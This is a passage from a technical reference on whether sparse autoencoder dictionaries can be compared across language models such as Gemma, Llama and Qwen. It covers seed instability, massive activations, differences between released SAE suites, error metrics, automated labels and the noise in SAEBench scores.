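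A second run might instead learn (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8), which are tilted along the third axis. This pair also reconstructs the activation exactly. But the cosine similarity between any latent from the first run and any from the second is 0.36, so the two runs have no latents in common.

The tilted latents also look very important when a researcher ablates them one at a time. Removing the first latent of the first pair leaves (50, −66.7, 0). This halves the PC1 component and leaves the other latent's sideways part uncancelled. Removing both latents would leave no sideways error. Delisle and Tan checked this in four models by removing only the part of each top-ranked latent that lay outside PC1. That alone reproduced 88 to 100 per cent of the damage from removing the whole latent.

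Each model had between 38 and 106 of these tilted latents, about 1 per cent of the dictionary. That is enough to fill a top 50. The table shows sharing rates for eight of the models, before and after Delisle and Tan corrected for PC1:

| Model | Variance along PC1 | Whole dictionary shared | Top 50 shared | Top 50 shared, PC1 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.9% | 47.8% | 6.0% | 99.5% |
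| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 46.6% | 5.5% | 73.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.9% | 66.2% | 39.5% | 94.5% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 96.4% | 62.9% | 6.0% | 92.0% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 95.7% | 62.4% | 4.0% | 95.5% |
| Pythia 160M | 93.4% | 49.0% | 13.0% | 83.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 78.1% | 58.1% | 87.0% | 93.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.0% | 58.1% | 92.0% | 94.5% |

The correction subtracts the PC1 component from every activation, trains the SAE on what remains, and adds the component back after reconstruction. This raised top-50 sharing to between 73 and 99.5 per cent in the affected models. The correction was largely unnecessary for the Gemma models, where PC1 is less dominant. For an existing SAE, Delisle and Tan suggest excluding latents that are even slightly aligned with PC1 from the ranking. This raised top-50 sharing to between 77.5 and 96 per cent without retraining.

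The same mechanism helps explain why an L1 penalty makes dictionaries agree more. In the toy case, the two tilted latents need a total activation of 167 and the single latent needs only 100, so the penalty is smaller for the single latent. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to their TopK SAEs on GPT-2, top-50 sharing rose from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1 per cent. The real dictionaries went from 65 partly aligned latents to about 1,300, rather than to a single PC1 latent, but most of the 1,300 now recurred in other runs.

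Removing PC1 did little to improve agreement in the rest of the dictionary, and whole-dictionary sharing was still between 44 and 68 per cent. Massive activations explain why the top of the ranking is so unreliable, but not most of the disagreement that Paulo and Belrose found.

### Different latents in the same subspace

A more optimistic explanation for the remaining disagreement is that the runs find the same structure but divide it up differently. Suppose one dictionary has latents along the three axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has latents along (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3). The highest similarity between a latent in one and a latent in the other is 2/3, so no latents match at a threshold of 0.7. But both sets span the same three-dimensional subspace, so any vector that can be built from one set can also be built from the other.

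Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues looked for this pattern in 96 TopK SAEs trained on the same GPT-2 activations with different seeds (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026). For each latent, they estimated the probability that a similar one would appear in another run. About 52 per cent of latents were stable, recurring in at least 95 per cent of the other runs. About 10 per cent were unstable, recurring in at most 5 per cent. More training reduced the unstable share, which levelled off at around 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens.

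The unstable latents mattered less to the model. They were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, against 0.44 per cent for stable ones, and they more often responded to surface patterns such as word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one to allow for the difference in frequency, but removing the unstable latents still did much less damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions. This doesn't contradict Delisle and Tan, because their unreliable latents are a small group at the very top of the ranking. Across the whole dictionary, they too found a weak positive correlation between a latent's importance and its reproducibility.

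The unstable latents also occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and they spanned approximately the same subspace from run to run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial 32-dimensional data built from 80 features with unrestricted directions and 20 features confined to a plane. TopK SAEs recovered the first 80 in nearly every run, but latents for the other 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. The experiment shows that a shared subspace is enough to cause unstable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

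Subspaces can also overlap by chance, especially large ones. The unstable latents in GPT-2 had an effective rank (roughly the number of dimensions they use) of 59 to 65 per cent of the whole space, and two random subspaces of that size overlap a lot. To correct for this, Delisle and Tan give the overlap expected by chance. Two random subspaces with p and q dimensions in a d-dimensional space have an expected overlap of max(p, q) / d, where 1 means that one subspace contains the other.

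They applied this to the latents most aligned with PC1. In GPT-2, these latents spanned 455 of 768 dimensions, and their overlap between seeds was 0.68, compared with 0.59 expected by chance. In Qwen2.5 7B, they spanned 141 of 3,584 dimensions, and the overlap was 0.36, compared with 0.04 expected by chance. The Qwen result is much stronger evidence of a reproducible subspace because its overlap is much further above chance.

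### Dictionary size changes the units

Even if every seed gave the same result, a researcher would still have to choose how many latents to train. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether some dictionary size might give a model's "canonical" features, meaning a set that is unique, complete (no feature is missing) and atomic (no feature can be broken into smaller ones).

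To test completeness, Leask and colleagues moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. If adding a latent improved the smaller dictionary's reconstruction, that dictionary had been missing some of the latent's information. For example, a GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", while the nearest latents in a dictionary of 768 had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. Other latents made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated information already there, but these could be swapped with their counterparts in the smaller dictionary.

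To test whether the first SAE's latents could be broken down further, they trained a second SAE on its decoder directions. This "meta-SAE" broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions.

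Training for sparsity favors such combinations in larger dictionaries because they reduce the number of active latents. A blue square activates two latents in a dictionary with separate "blue" and "square" latents, but only one in a dictionary with a "blue square" latent. So if a Llama dictionary has "blue" and "square" and a Gemma dictionary has "blue square", the mismatch may come from the dictionaries rather than the models. Using the same number of latents for both models doesn't guarantee the same level of detail, because the models may represent different numbers of features.

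The matching threshold raises a similar problem, because a cutoff that works for one model can be wrong for another. Leask and colleagues used 0.7 to separate new latents from duplicates in GPT-2, but 0.4 for Gemma Scope, based on exploratory analysis.

### Baselines for a comparison between models

A study that reports a cross-model match rate should also report, as a baseline, the match rate between seeds for each model. The baseline SAEs need the same size, sparsity, training budget and type as those in the main comparison, since agreement depends on all of these. The baseline also has to cover the same selection of latents. In Delisle and Tan's standard SAEs, top-50 sharing between seeds was 6 per cent in Qwen2.5 7B and 92 per cent in Gemma 2 9B. A study that looked for Gemma's top 50 among Qwen's would probably find few of them, but it would also find few of the top 50 from a second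 Qwen dictionary.

The baseline should also use the same matching method. In two small GPT-2 dictionaries, Leask and colleagues found that decoder similarity closely tracked activation similarity for well-matched latents. But *Null-Calibrated Evaluation* found that the two measures can improve at different rates during training. So researchers who match latents between models by their activations should do the same between seeds, instead of quoting a published figure for decoder similarity.

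The seeds also have to be different, and released SAEs may share one. Paulo and Belrose learned from Gemma Scope's developers that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed. They suspect this explains some of the close matches that other researchers had found between SAEs on neighbouring layers of Gemma 2.

Random baselines are also needed, because good scores on other tests don't rule out chance. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs with some of their weights frozen at random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* found that SAEs can get similar interpretability scores on a trained model and on one with random weights. A shared label from an automated pipeline is therefore weak evidence that two latents represent the same thing. Reproducibility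 is a better test, because the stable share fell sharply when Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialized GPT-2, even though the automatic explanations could still score well.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* that researchers should report agreement between runs as a standard measure, alongside reconstruction. It would also help to compare models using only the latents that recur across seeds in each one. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, kept the most reproducible ones, and after brief further training got a dictionary that reconstructed activations almost as well as a standard SAE.

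Whether to compare latents or subspaces depends on the claim. A claim that ablating one particular latent changes behaviour in the same way in Llama and Gemma requires that latent to recur across seeds in both. Subspaces are the better unit when individual latents don't recur but their span does, as long as the overlap is well above chance. They also suit features that have no natural axes. For example, Leask and colleagues cite earlier work in which a group of GPT-2 latents represented the days of the week as a circle. Any two perpendicular axes describe the plane of a circle equally well, so dictionaries trained with different seeds, or on different models that represent the week in the same way, could learn different axes.

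## Can the dictionaries released by different developers be compared?

Few researchers train their own SAEs on a large model, because it costs too much. To make Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues used more than a fifth as much computing power as OpenAI needed to train GPT-3. Comparisons between Gemma, Llama and Qwen will therefore usually rely on dictionaries from separate teams, which each chose their own training text, dictionary size and error measure. If the results differ, the cause may be the models or only the teams' choices.

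### Five suites

An SAE suite is a collection of SAEs that covers many layers or sizes of one model family. Google's Gemma Scope has more than 400 SAEs in its main release, and *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extends that work to the Gemma 3 models. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) provides 256 SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and comes from Fudan University and two Shanghai laboratories rather than the model's developer. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, covers seven models, including two mixture-of-experts models. The Qwen3-Instruct SAE suite comes from He, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba and the Beijing Institute of Technology.

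In the table, "chat" means instruction-tuned, and K stands for 1,024 latents.

| | Gemma Scope | Llama Scope | Gemma Scope 2 | Qwen-Scope | Qwen3-Instruct SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released by | Google DeepMind, 2024 | Fudan University and Shanghai laboratories, 2024 | Google, 2025 | Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026 | Alibaba and Beijing Institute of Technology, 2026 |
| Models | Gemma 2 2B and 9B; three layers of 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | Qwen3 1.7B, 8B and 30B-A3B; Qwen3.5 2B, 9B, 27B and 35B-A3B | Qwen3 1.7B and 4B; layers 0–8 of 8B |
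| Base or chat | Base; also three layers of 9B chat | Base | Both | Base, except Qwen3.5 27B (chat) | Chat |
| Sites | Residual stream, attention, MLP; transcoders for 2B | Residual stream, attention, MLP; transcoders | Residual stream, attention, MLP; transcoders; some multi-layer dictionaries | Residual stream | Residual stream, attention, MLP (8B: residual stream only) |
| Training text | Like Gemma 1's pretraining text; not public | SlimPajama; public | Like Gemma 3's pretraining text; not public. Chat: Gemma's answers to public prompts | In-house pretraining text; not public | FineWeb-Edu; public |
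| Activation function | JumpReLU | TopK, converted to JumpReLU | JumpReLU | TopK | JumpReLU |
| Widths | 16K to 1M | 32K, 128K | 16K to 1M | 32K, 64K, 80K, 128K | 16K, 65K |
| L0 | Several values per site | 50 | Targets from 10 to 150 | 50, 100 | 80, 160 |
| Excluded | Start, end and padding tokens | Start and end tokens | Start, end and padding tokens (stated for evaluation) | Activations with very large norms; cutoff not given | Nothing stated |

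The first four suites have open weights. He, Wang and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that they would release theirs "in the coming months".

### Loading and browsing

SAELens is an open-source Python library that loads published SAEs, including Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. Different releases store their weights under different names, and SAELens turns each into the same kind of object, with one function to encode an activation and another to decode it. It does for dictionaries roughly what nnterp does for models. The researcher still has to supply activations from the right site, scaled as the SAE requires.

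Neuronpedia is a website with a page for each latent. The page typically shows an automatically written label and the texts that activate the latent most strongly. Lieberum and colleagues worked with Neuronpedia's developers on an interactive demo of Gemma Scope, and the Gemma Scope 2 version adds diagrams of how transcoder latents influence one another.

He, Shu and colleagues hoped that open SAEs would become a "common language" for researchers. SAELens and Neuronpedia provide common access to the dictionaries, but the dictionaries still differ in every way the table lists.

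### What the differences do to a comparison

All five suites cover the residual stream, so it is the safest site for a comparison. "Attention output" can refer to two different sites. Both Gemma suites use the attention heads' outputs before the model multiplies them by the output matrix, W_O, while Qwen3-Instruct SAE uses the result after that step. Each head has its own entries in the vector until W_O combines the heads' contributions into a sum in the residual stream's coordinates. A latent for one attention head could therefore be easy to recognise in a Gemma dictionary and much harder in a Qwen one.

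The same layer number can also refer to different positions in different suites. The list of releases in *Qwen-Scope* numbers the layers of Qwen3 1.7B from 1 to 28, while the other suites count from zero.

Transcoders need a further check. Llama Scope's transcoders predict an MLP's output entirely from latents. Gemma Scope 2 also has "skip" versions, which add a learned linear function of the MLP's input:

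ŷ = W_dec f + b_dec + W_skip x

The skip term, W_skip, can handle the linear part of the MLP's behaviour, so the latents don't have to. A feature that appears as a latent in a Llama transcoder might therefore be captured by W_skip instead of a latent in a Gemma 3 transcoder. McDougall and colleagues released versions with and without the skip term, and the version without it is the better match for Llama Scope.

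The training text affects which latents an SAE learns, because a latent for something the text rarely contains does little to improve its reconstructions. When Lieberum and colleagues tested Gemma Scope on several kinds of text, inserting the reconstructions into the model hurt its performance most on Europarl, a multilingual collection. They suspect this is because the training text was mostly English. The Qwen3-Instruct SAE learned from educational web pages, so if it lacks a latent for informal chat, that might be due more to the text than to the model. If a developer keeps the training text private, outsiders can't check this or train a matching dictionary on another model.

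Published L0 values are unreliable on new text, even though L0 looks like the easiest column to match. Llama Scope's SAEs kept exactly 50 latents per token during training. After training, He, Shu and colleagues replaced this rule with a fixed threshold, chosen so that 50 latents would be active on average. When Delisle and Tan ran six of these SAEs on Wikipedia text in 128-token pieces, they measured L0 values of only 29 to 35. Gemma Scope's labels were within 20% of the measured values. Gemma Scope 2 SAEs labelled "small" had 20 to 24 active latents, although the smallest target in the paper is 10.

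Dictionary widths can be matched by the number of latents or by the ratio of latents to the activation's length. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B are close on both measures. Each has a dictionary of 131,072 latents for every layer's residual stream, which is 37 times the activation's length for Gemma and 32 times for Llama. Qwen-Scope's dictionary for Qwen3 8B has 65,536 latents, or 16 times the activation's length. For the two mixture-of-experts models, Qwen-Scope uses an L0 of 50 for the narrow dictionary and 100 for the wide one, so the two dictionaries differ in sparsity as well as width.

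Training penalties can remove a whole class of latents. Gemma Scope contains a cluster of latents active on a very large share of tokens. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues penalised such latents, and they report that an aggressive version of the penalty eliminates every latent active on more than 10 per cent of tokens. If a frequently active latent in a Gemma 2 dictionary has no counterpart in a Gemma 3 dictionary, the penalty is an obvious possible cause.

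The two suites that cover Qwen3 1.7B show how these differences add up. Qwen-Scope's dictionaries for the base version use TopK and were trained on private text, with extreme activations removed. Qwen3-Instruct SAE's dictionaries for the chat version use JumpReLU and were trained on FineWeb-Edu, with different widths and L0 values. If a researcher found a refusal latent only in the chat dictionary, chat training would be one of at least six possible explanations.

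For one combination of width and L0, Gemma Scope 2 includes SAEs trained from additional seeds at four layers of each model. Researchers can use these to measure how well two dictionaries of the same model agree, without training any themselves, which makes comparisons between dictionaries easier to interpret.

### From base model to chat model

Developers make a chat model by further training a base model, which has only learned to continue text. Most of the released dictionaries come from base models, but much safety research concerns chat models, so researchers need to know whether a base model's dictionary still works on the chat version.

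Lieberum and colleagues tested whether SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B also work on the chat version, using 1,024 responses written by the chat model. They replaced the chat model's residual stream activations with SAE reconstructions and measured the increase in next-token prediction loss. The base SAEs raised the loss almost as little as SAEs trained on the chat model, but they left a larger fraction of the activations' variance unexplained (FVU). Lieberum and colleagues suggest that chat training mostly changes how strongly the model uses its existing features, and adds some new ones that have little effect on the next token. Missing those new features would raise FVU without raising the loss much.

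He, Shu and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 real chat histories to test 64 residual stream SAEs trained on the base model. Except at the last layer, they found no significant rise in L0 or in the damage to predictions. At layer 15, one SAE's reconstructions raised the loss by 0.162 in the base model and 0.090 in the chat model. They caution that this doesn't mean the SAE suits the chat model better, since predictions on chat data may be less sensitive to errors.

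Both tests show that the base dictionary can still reconstruct the activations, but not that each latent keeps its meaning. A latent that responds to apologies in web text could become part of how the chat model refuses requests, and a label based on web text wouldn't describe that new role. Features that exist only in the chat model are a bigger problem, because they may be the ones a study of refusal needs.

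"Trained on the chat model" also covers three different recipes:

- For Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues took ordinary pretraining documents and added the markers that surround messages in a chat. They left out the tokens of the opening marker, whose activations are much larger than the rest.
- McDougall and colleagues started from the finished base SAEs and trained them further on conversations, with responses written by the Gemma 3 chat models.
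- He, Wang and colleagues trained on FineWeb-Edu, which contains web pages and not conversations.

The Gemma Scope 2 recipe lets researchers pair latents by index, because latent 500 in the chat dictionary, for example, started as latent 500 in the base dictionary. But this shared starting point could also keep the two dictionaries more alike than they would be if trained independently, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the base and chat models share features.

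### How one direction can dominate the error

Error figures for two models may not be comparable even when the text and L0 are the same. Massive activations can make the residual stream vary mostly along one direction, the first principal component (PC1) (see the previous section). FVU weights each direction by its share of the variance, so PC1 can determine most of the score.

To see this, split the SAE's error on each token into the part along PC1 and the part perpendicular to it. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared lengths of the parts add up to the squared length of the whole. Let E₁ and E₂ be the average squared errors along PC1 and outside it, V the total variance, and w₁ the share of variance along PC1. The variance along PC1 is then w₁V, and the variance outside it is (1 − w₁)V. This gives

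FVU_total = (E₁ + E₂) / V

= w₁ × E₁/(w₁V) + (1 − w₁) × E₂/((1 − w₁)V)

= w₁ × FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁) × FVU_content

FVU_content is the share of the variance outside PC1 that the SAE misses.

Suppose PC1 holds 95 per cent of the variance in model A, and an SAE misses 0.1 per cent of the variance along PC1 and 20 per cent of the rest. Then FVU_total = 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.011, so the SAE explains 98.9 per cent of the variance. Suppose PC1 holds only 30 per cent in model B, and another SAE misses the same shares. Then FVU_total = 0.3 × 0.001 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.140, so this SAE explains 86 per cent. The first SAE looks better, although both do equally well along PC1 and in the other directions.

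When the error along PC1 is negligible, the ratio of content FVU to total FVU is about 1/(1 − w₁). For model A this gives 20, close to the exact value of 18.3. Delisle and Tan found more extreme real cases. The SAEs they trained on Qwen2.5 7B explain 99.96 per cent of the total variance but miss 33 per cent of the variance outside PC1.

### An audit of released dictionaries

Delisle and Tan then measured both kinds of FVU for published SAEs on the same Wikipedia text. A ratio of 1 between the two means PC1 has no effect on the score.

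| Suite | SAEs tested | Median ratio of content to total FVU | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | 6 | 1.02 | 1.02–1.06 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs | 2 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Gemma Scope | 24, on Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 1.05 | 1.04–1.56 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | 12, all on Gemma 3 1B | 2.1 | 1.35–2.20 |
| Qwen-Scope, all activations | 6, all on Qwen3 8B | 98.8 | 4.0–220 |
| Qwen-Scope, extreme norms excluded | The same 6 | About 1.03 | 1.02–1.09 |

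The sample for Gemma Scope 2 includes only one of its five model sizes, so the median of 2.1 may not hold for the larger ones.

The ratio of 98.8 for Qwen-Scope mostly reflects how the SAEs were trained. The Qwen Team filtered out activations with extreme norms, so the SAEs never learned to reconstruct them. When Delisle and Tan included those activations, one SAE at layer 18 had a content FVU of 20.8, which means its error outside PC1 was about 21 times that of guessing the average. When they excluded them, 0.8 per cent of the total, content FVU fell to 0.34. The formula 1/(1 − w₁) also fails on the unfiltered data. At layer 7 it predicts a ratio of about 345, but the measured ratio for one SAE was 175, because the SAE also missed about half the variance along PC1.

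*Qwen-Scope* doesn't give the cutoff for "extreme", so Delisle and Tan tried 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm. The choice made no difference at layers 7 and 18. At layer 30, the cutoff of 20 removed nothing and left the ratio at about 4, while the other two brought it down to 1.09. Filtering can also make a good SAE look worse. Excluding the extreme activations raised one layer 30 SAE's total FVU from 0.07 to 0.28, even though the tokens were almost the same.

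Studies that exclude special tokens still need a rule about activation norms, because models differ in where their massive activations occur. Excluding the first position cuts PC1's share of the variance from 97 to 3 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B, but leaves it at 99.7 per cent in Qwen2.5 7B.

Scaling matters just as much. OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs are designed for activations that have been centred and scaled to length one. Delisle and Tan found that the same GPT-2 dictionary has a ratio of 1.03 when they measure error after this scaling, and 10.9 when they first convert the reconstructions back to the original scale.

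Even the length of the test passages changes the result. In short passages, first tokens and their massive activations make up a larger share of the data. For a released Pythia 160M SAE, total FVU was 0.024 on 128-token passages and 0.119 on 2,049-token passages, while content FVU changed little, from 0.194 to 0.178.

These effects can reverse a ranking. Two SAEs in the audit, a Gemma Scope dictionary for the middle of Gemma 2 9B and a Llama Scope dictionary for the middle of Llama 3.1 8B, both have an L0 of 35.1:

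| SAE | Width | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 21 | 16K | 0.249 | 0.386 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | 128K | 0.318 | 0.325 |

The Gemma SAE looks better on total FVU, even though its dictionary has an eighth as many latents, but the Llama SAE is better on the variance outside PC1. The ratios imply that PC1 holds about 36 per cent of the variance at the Gemma layer and 2 per cent at the Llama layer. Neither column is right for every purpose, since a model may need the signal along PC1 to work properly. But a researcher who sees only total FVU would wrongly conclude that the Gemma SAE also captures the rest of the variance better.

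The figures in the suites' own papers are even harder to compare than the audit's, because each team tested on its own kind of text. Llama Scope also defines explained variance differently. It divides the squared error by the squared length of the activation, without subtracting the average activation first. In the three-token example from the start of this reference, the total error was 2 and the explained variance was 0.75. The squared lengths of the activations (3, 1), (5, 1) and (4, 4) add up to 68, so the same SAE would score 1 − 2/68 = 0.97 under Llama Scope's definition.

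The increase in prediction loss, which Lieberum and colleagues treat as their main measure, doesn't depend on variance. But it has another drawback for comparisons between model families, because the loss is averaged per token and Gemma, Llama and Qwen split the same sentence into different tokens.

### Why two latents with the same label can be different

A suite contains far too many latents for people to label by hand, so language models write the labels. Researchers usually collect the passages on which a latent is most active, show them to a stronger model and ask what they have in common, a procedure *Qwen-Scope* also describes. He, Shu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the 20 most activating passages for each latent in a sample, and asked it to describe the pattern and score its clarity from 1 to 5. When they checked by hand, they found no discernible pattern in about 10 per cent of the latents.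 They didn't distinguish between scores of 2 and 5 because they found it hard to separate them clearly.

Other teams test whether the label predicts when the latent is active. For Gemma Scope, a model used each label to predict how active the latent would be on each token, and the researchers correlated the predictions with the real values. For Gemma Scope 2, a model received the label and a shuffled list of passages, and had to pick out the passages on which the latent was active. Scores from different tests can't be compared with each other.

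The choice of labelling model also affects the score. Delisle and Tan had Qwen2.5 32B write labels for the 100 most important latents in a Pythia 1.4B dictionary, and had Mistral Small use the labels to tell active passages from inactive ones. The average score was 0.551, where 0.5 is chance. When the two models swapped roles, the score for the same latents rose to 0.669.

Suppose a latent in a Gemma dictionary and a latent in a Llama dictionary both have the label "French text". The Gemma latent might be active on every French word, and the Llama latent only on the first French word after a passage in English. The 20 passages that activate each latent most strongly would all contain French, so a labelling model could easily give both the same label. But on a ten-word French sentence in an English article, the Gemma latent would be active ten times and the Llama latent once. A label also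 describes only the inputs that activate a latent, not how the latent affects the output, so suppressing the two latents could have different effects.

Labels also tend to be broad. He, Shu and colleagues looked at 36 latents with similar directions in three dictionaries for the same layer of Llama. GPT-4o's descriptions related all 36 to harmful events such as wars, pandemics and natural disasters, even though the least similar pair had a cosine similarity of only 0.28. A search for "disasters" in this layer would therefore return many latents, and matching by label with a Gemma dictionary could pick any of them. The wider dictionary had a latent specifically for Brexit, while its nearest neighbour in the narrower ones covered historical movements in general. So two dictionaries can have different labels for the same topic just because they differ in size.

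The opposite error is also possible, since two labelling models may describe the same latent in different words. A good interpretability score can't rule out either error, especially as *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* found similar scores for trained and random models. The interpretable latents in several suites may be evidence, as He, Wang and colleagues argue, that SAE-based interpretability reflects general properties of language models. But finding readable latents in both Gemma and Llama isn't evidence that the models share particular features. Researchers can use labels to find candidate matches, then compare them by running both models on the same text.

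### What a release would need to report

A latent's number identifies it only if the exact dictionary is also specified. He, Wang and colleagues list their refusal latent for Qwen3 1.7B as number 10,661 at layer 18. They trained four residual stream dictionaries for that layer, with two widths and two L0 values, and each has a latent 10,661.

Comparison tables in papers aren't a safe substitute for metadata from the developers. The one in the Qwen3-Instruct SAE paper omits Gemma Scope 2's million-latent dictionaries and Qwen-Scope's 128K ones. For another team to set a release's numbers beside its own, the release would need to include:

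- the exact model version, whether it is base or chat, and the software and number format used to read the activations
- the site as a point in the computation (for attention, before or after W_O), and whether layer numbers start at zero or one
- the training text or a public sample of it, the number of tokens and the length of the passages
- the excluded tokens, and the cutoff for any filter on norms
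- any centring or scaling that the SAE expects, and whether the error figures come from before or after it
- the width, activation function, sparsity penalties and seed, and for chat dictionaries whether training started from a base SAE
- L0 and FVU on a shared public text with a fixed passage length, along with the formula for FVU, PC1's share of the variance and the content FVU
- for labels, the model that wrote them, its prompt, how the passages were chosen, and the model and test that scored them

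Developers could add most of this to existing releases without retraining. An outside team can also measure L0 and both kinds of FVU from open weights, as Delisle and Tan did, but it can't recover Qwen-Scope's norm cutoff or the private training text.

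## Do benchmarks put interpretability methods on one scale?

Developers test their SAEs on different texts and with different error formulas, so readers can't tell from the published figures which SAE is better. A benchmark uses the same models, tasks and scoring for every entry, and often sets a budget, such as how many latents a method may use for each task. Developers still make other choices, so if one team trains its SAE on ten times as much text as another, a gap between their scores could come from the architecture or from the extra text.

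Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *SAEBench* by training their own SAEs. The suite has more than 200, across seven architectures, three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and L0 values from roughly 20 to 1,000. They trained these on one middle layer each of Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, and also ran the tests on Gemma Scope's SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

### Eight tests for a dictionary

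| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can use a latent's written description to predict which passages activate it |
| Sparse probing | How accurately a classifier can detect a concept, such as a profession, from only a few latents |
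| Feature absorption | How often a general latent ("starts with S") stays silent because a more specific one ("short") has taken over its role |
| RAVEL | Whether changing latents can alter one fact (Paris is in Japan) and leave a related one intact (people there speak French) |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents lowers accuracy on hazardous biology questions but not on other subjects |
| Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) | Whether removing a few latents stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant clue |
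| Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing the latents for one class damages only that class's classifier |

SCR and TPP were new in this benchmark. For SCR, Karvonen and colleagues train a classifier on biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so it can use gender to guess the profession. They then remove the latents most associated with gender and test the classifier on a balanced set. Suppose its accuracy on that set is 60 per cent before the removal and 75 per cent after, and a classifier trained on unbiased data gets 90 per cent. The removal closed half the gap, so the SCR score is 0.5. For TPP, suppose removing the "nurse" latents lowers the nurse classifier's accuracy by 20 percentage points and the accuracy of the classifiers for other professions by 5 points on average. The TPP score is then the difference, 0.15.

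The main result is that, at the usual L0 values, Matryoshka SAEs did best or nearly best on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. However, they reconstructed activations slightly worse than TopK SAEs and BatchTopK SAEs (which limit active latents across a whole batch of tokens instead of for each token). Matryoshka SAEs train several nested dictionaries at once. For example, the first 2,000 latents might have to reconstruct the activation on their own, and so might the first 8,000. This pushes general concepts into the early latents and discourages absorption.

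Increasing dictionary size from 4,000 to 65,000 latents generally improved reconstruction and automated interpretability, but made absorption and SCR worse for most architectures. A team that picked its SAE by reconstruction error alone would have missed the architecture that did best on most of the other tests. Karvonen and colleagues decline to combine the eight scores into one because any weighting would be arbitrary.

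### When a difference is larger than the noise

These comparisons assume that a higher score means a better SAE. David Chanin, who co-authored SAEBench, tested that assumption for six of the benchmark's measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). He first ran each measure five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed of the evaluation, so any spread in the scores is noise.

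To decide whether two SAEs really differ, he uses a t-test. If s is the standard deviation between runs, and a researcher has run each SAE once, the smallest difference that is reliable at the 95 per cent level is

|Δ|* = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s

The √2 accounts for noise in both scores. The factor of 2.78 would be 1.96 if s were known exactly, but five runs give only a rough estimate of it.

| Test | Mean score | s | Smallest reliable difference |
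|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The measure called sae-probes is a later version of sparse probing. It uses 113 datasets instead of 5 and tunes each classifier by cross-validation.

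Suppose two SAEs score 0.80 and 0.82. On sae-probes with five latents, the gap of 0.02 is well above the threshold of 0.008. On ordinary sparse probing with one latent, the threshold is 0.035, so the same gap could easily be chance. For TPP with 10 latents removed, the mean score was 0.025 and s was 0.010, which gives a threshold of 0.039, higher than the mean score.

Averaging several runs lowers the threshold. With five runs of each SAE, Chanin's formula gives about 1.5 s, although he quotes roughly 1.0 s, which doesn't follow from the formula. The noise varies by up to a factor of two between SAEs, so the table is a rule of thumb for other SAEs.

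These thresholds cover only the noise in the evaluation. The SAE's training seed also matters when comparing training methods, because it changes which latents the SAE learns. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma 2 2B, three times each, and compared the variation between variants with that between seeds and between checkpoints. Only 7 of 34 scores gave a reliable signal about the variant: four basic measures such as reconstruction error, two versions of sae-probes, and RAVEL's disentanglement score. Even for sae-probes, the choice of variant accounted for only about a quarter of the variance. For nine scores, a different variant scored best under each of the three seeds. With four variants and three seeds, this would happen to a given score 38 per cent of the time by chance alone.

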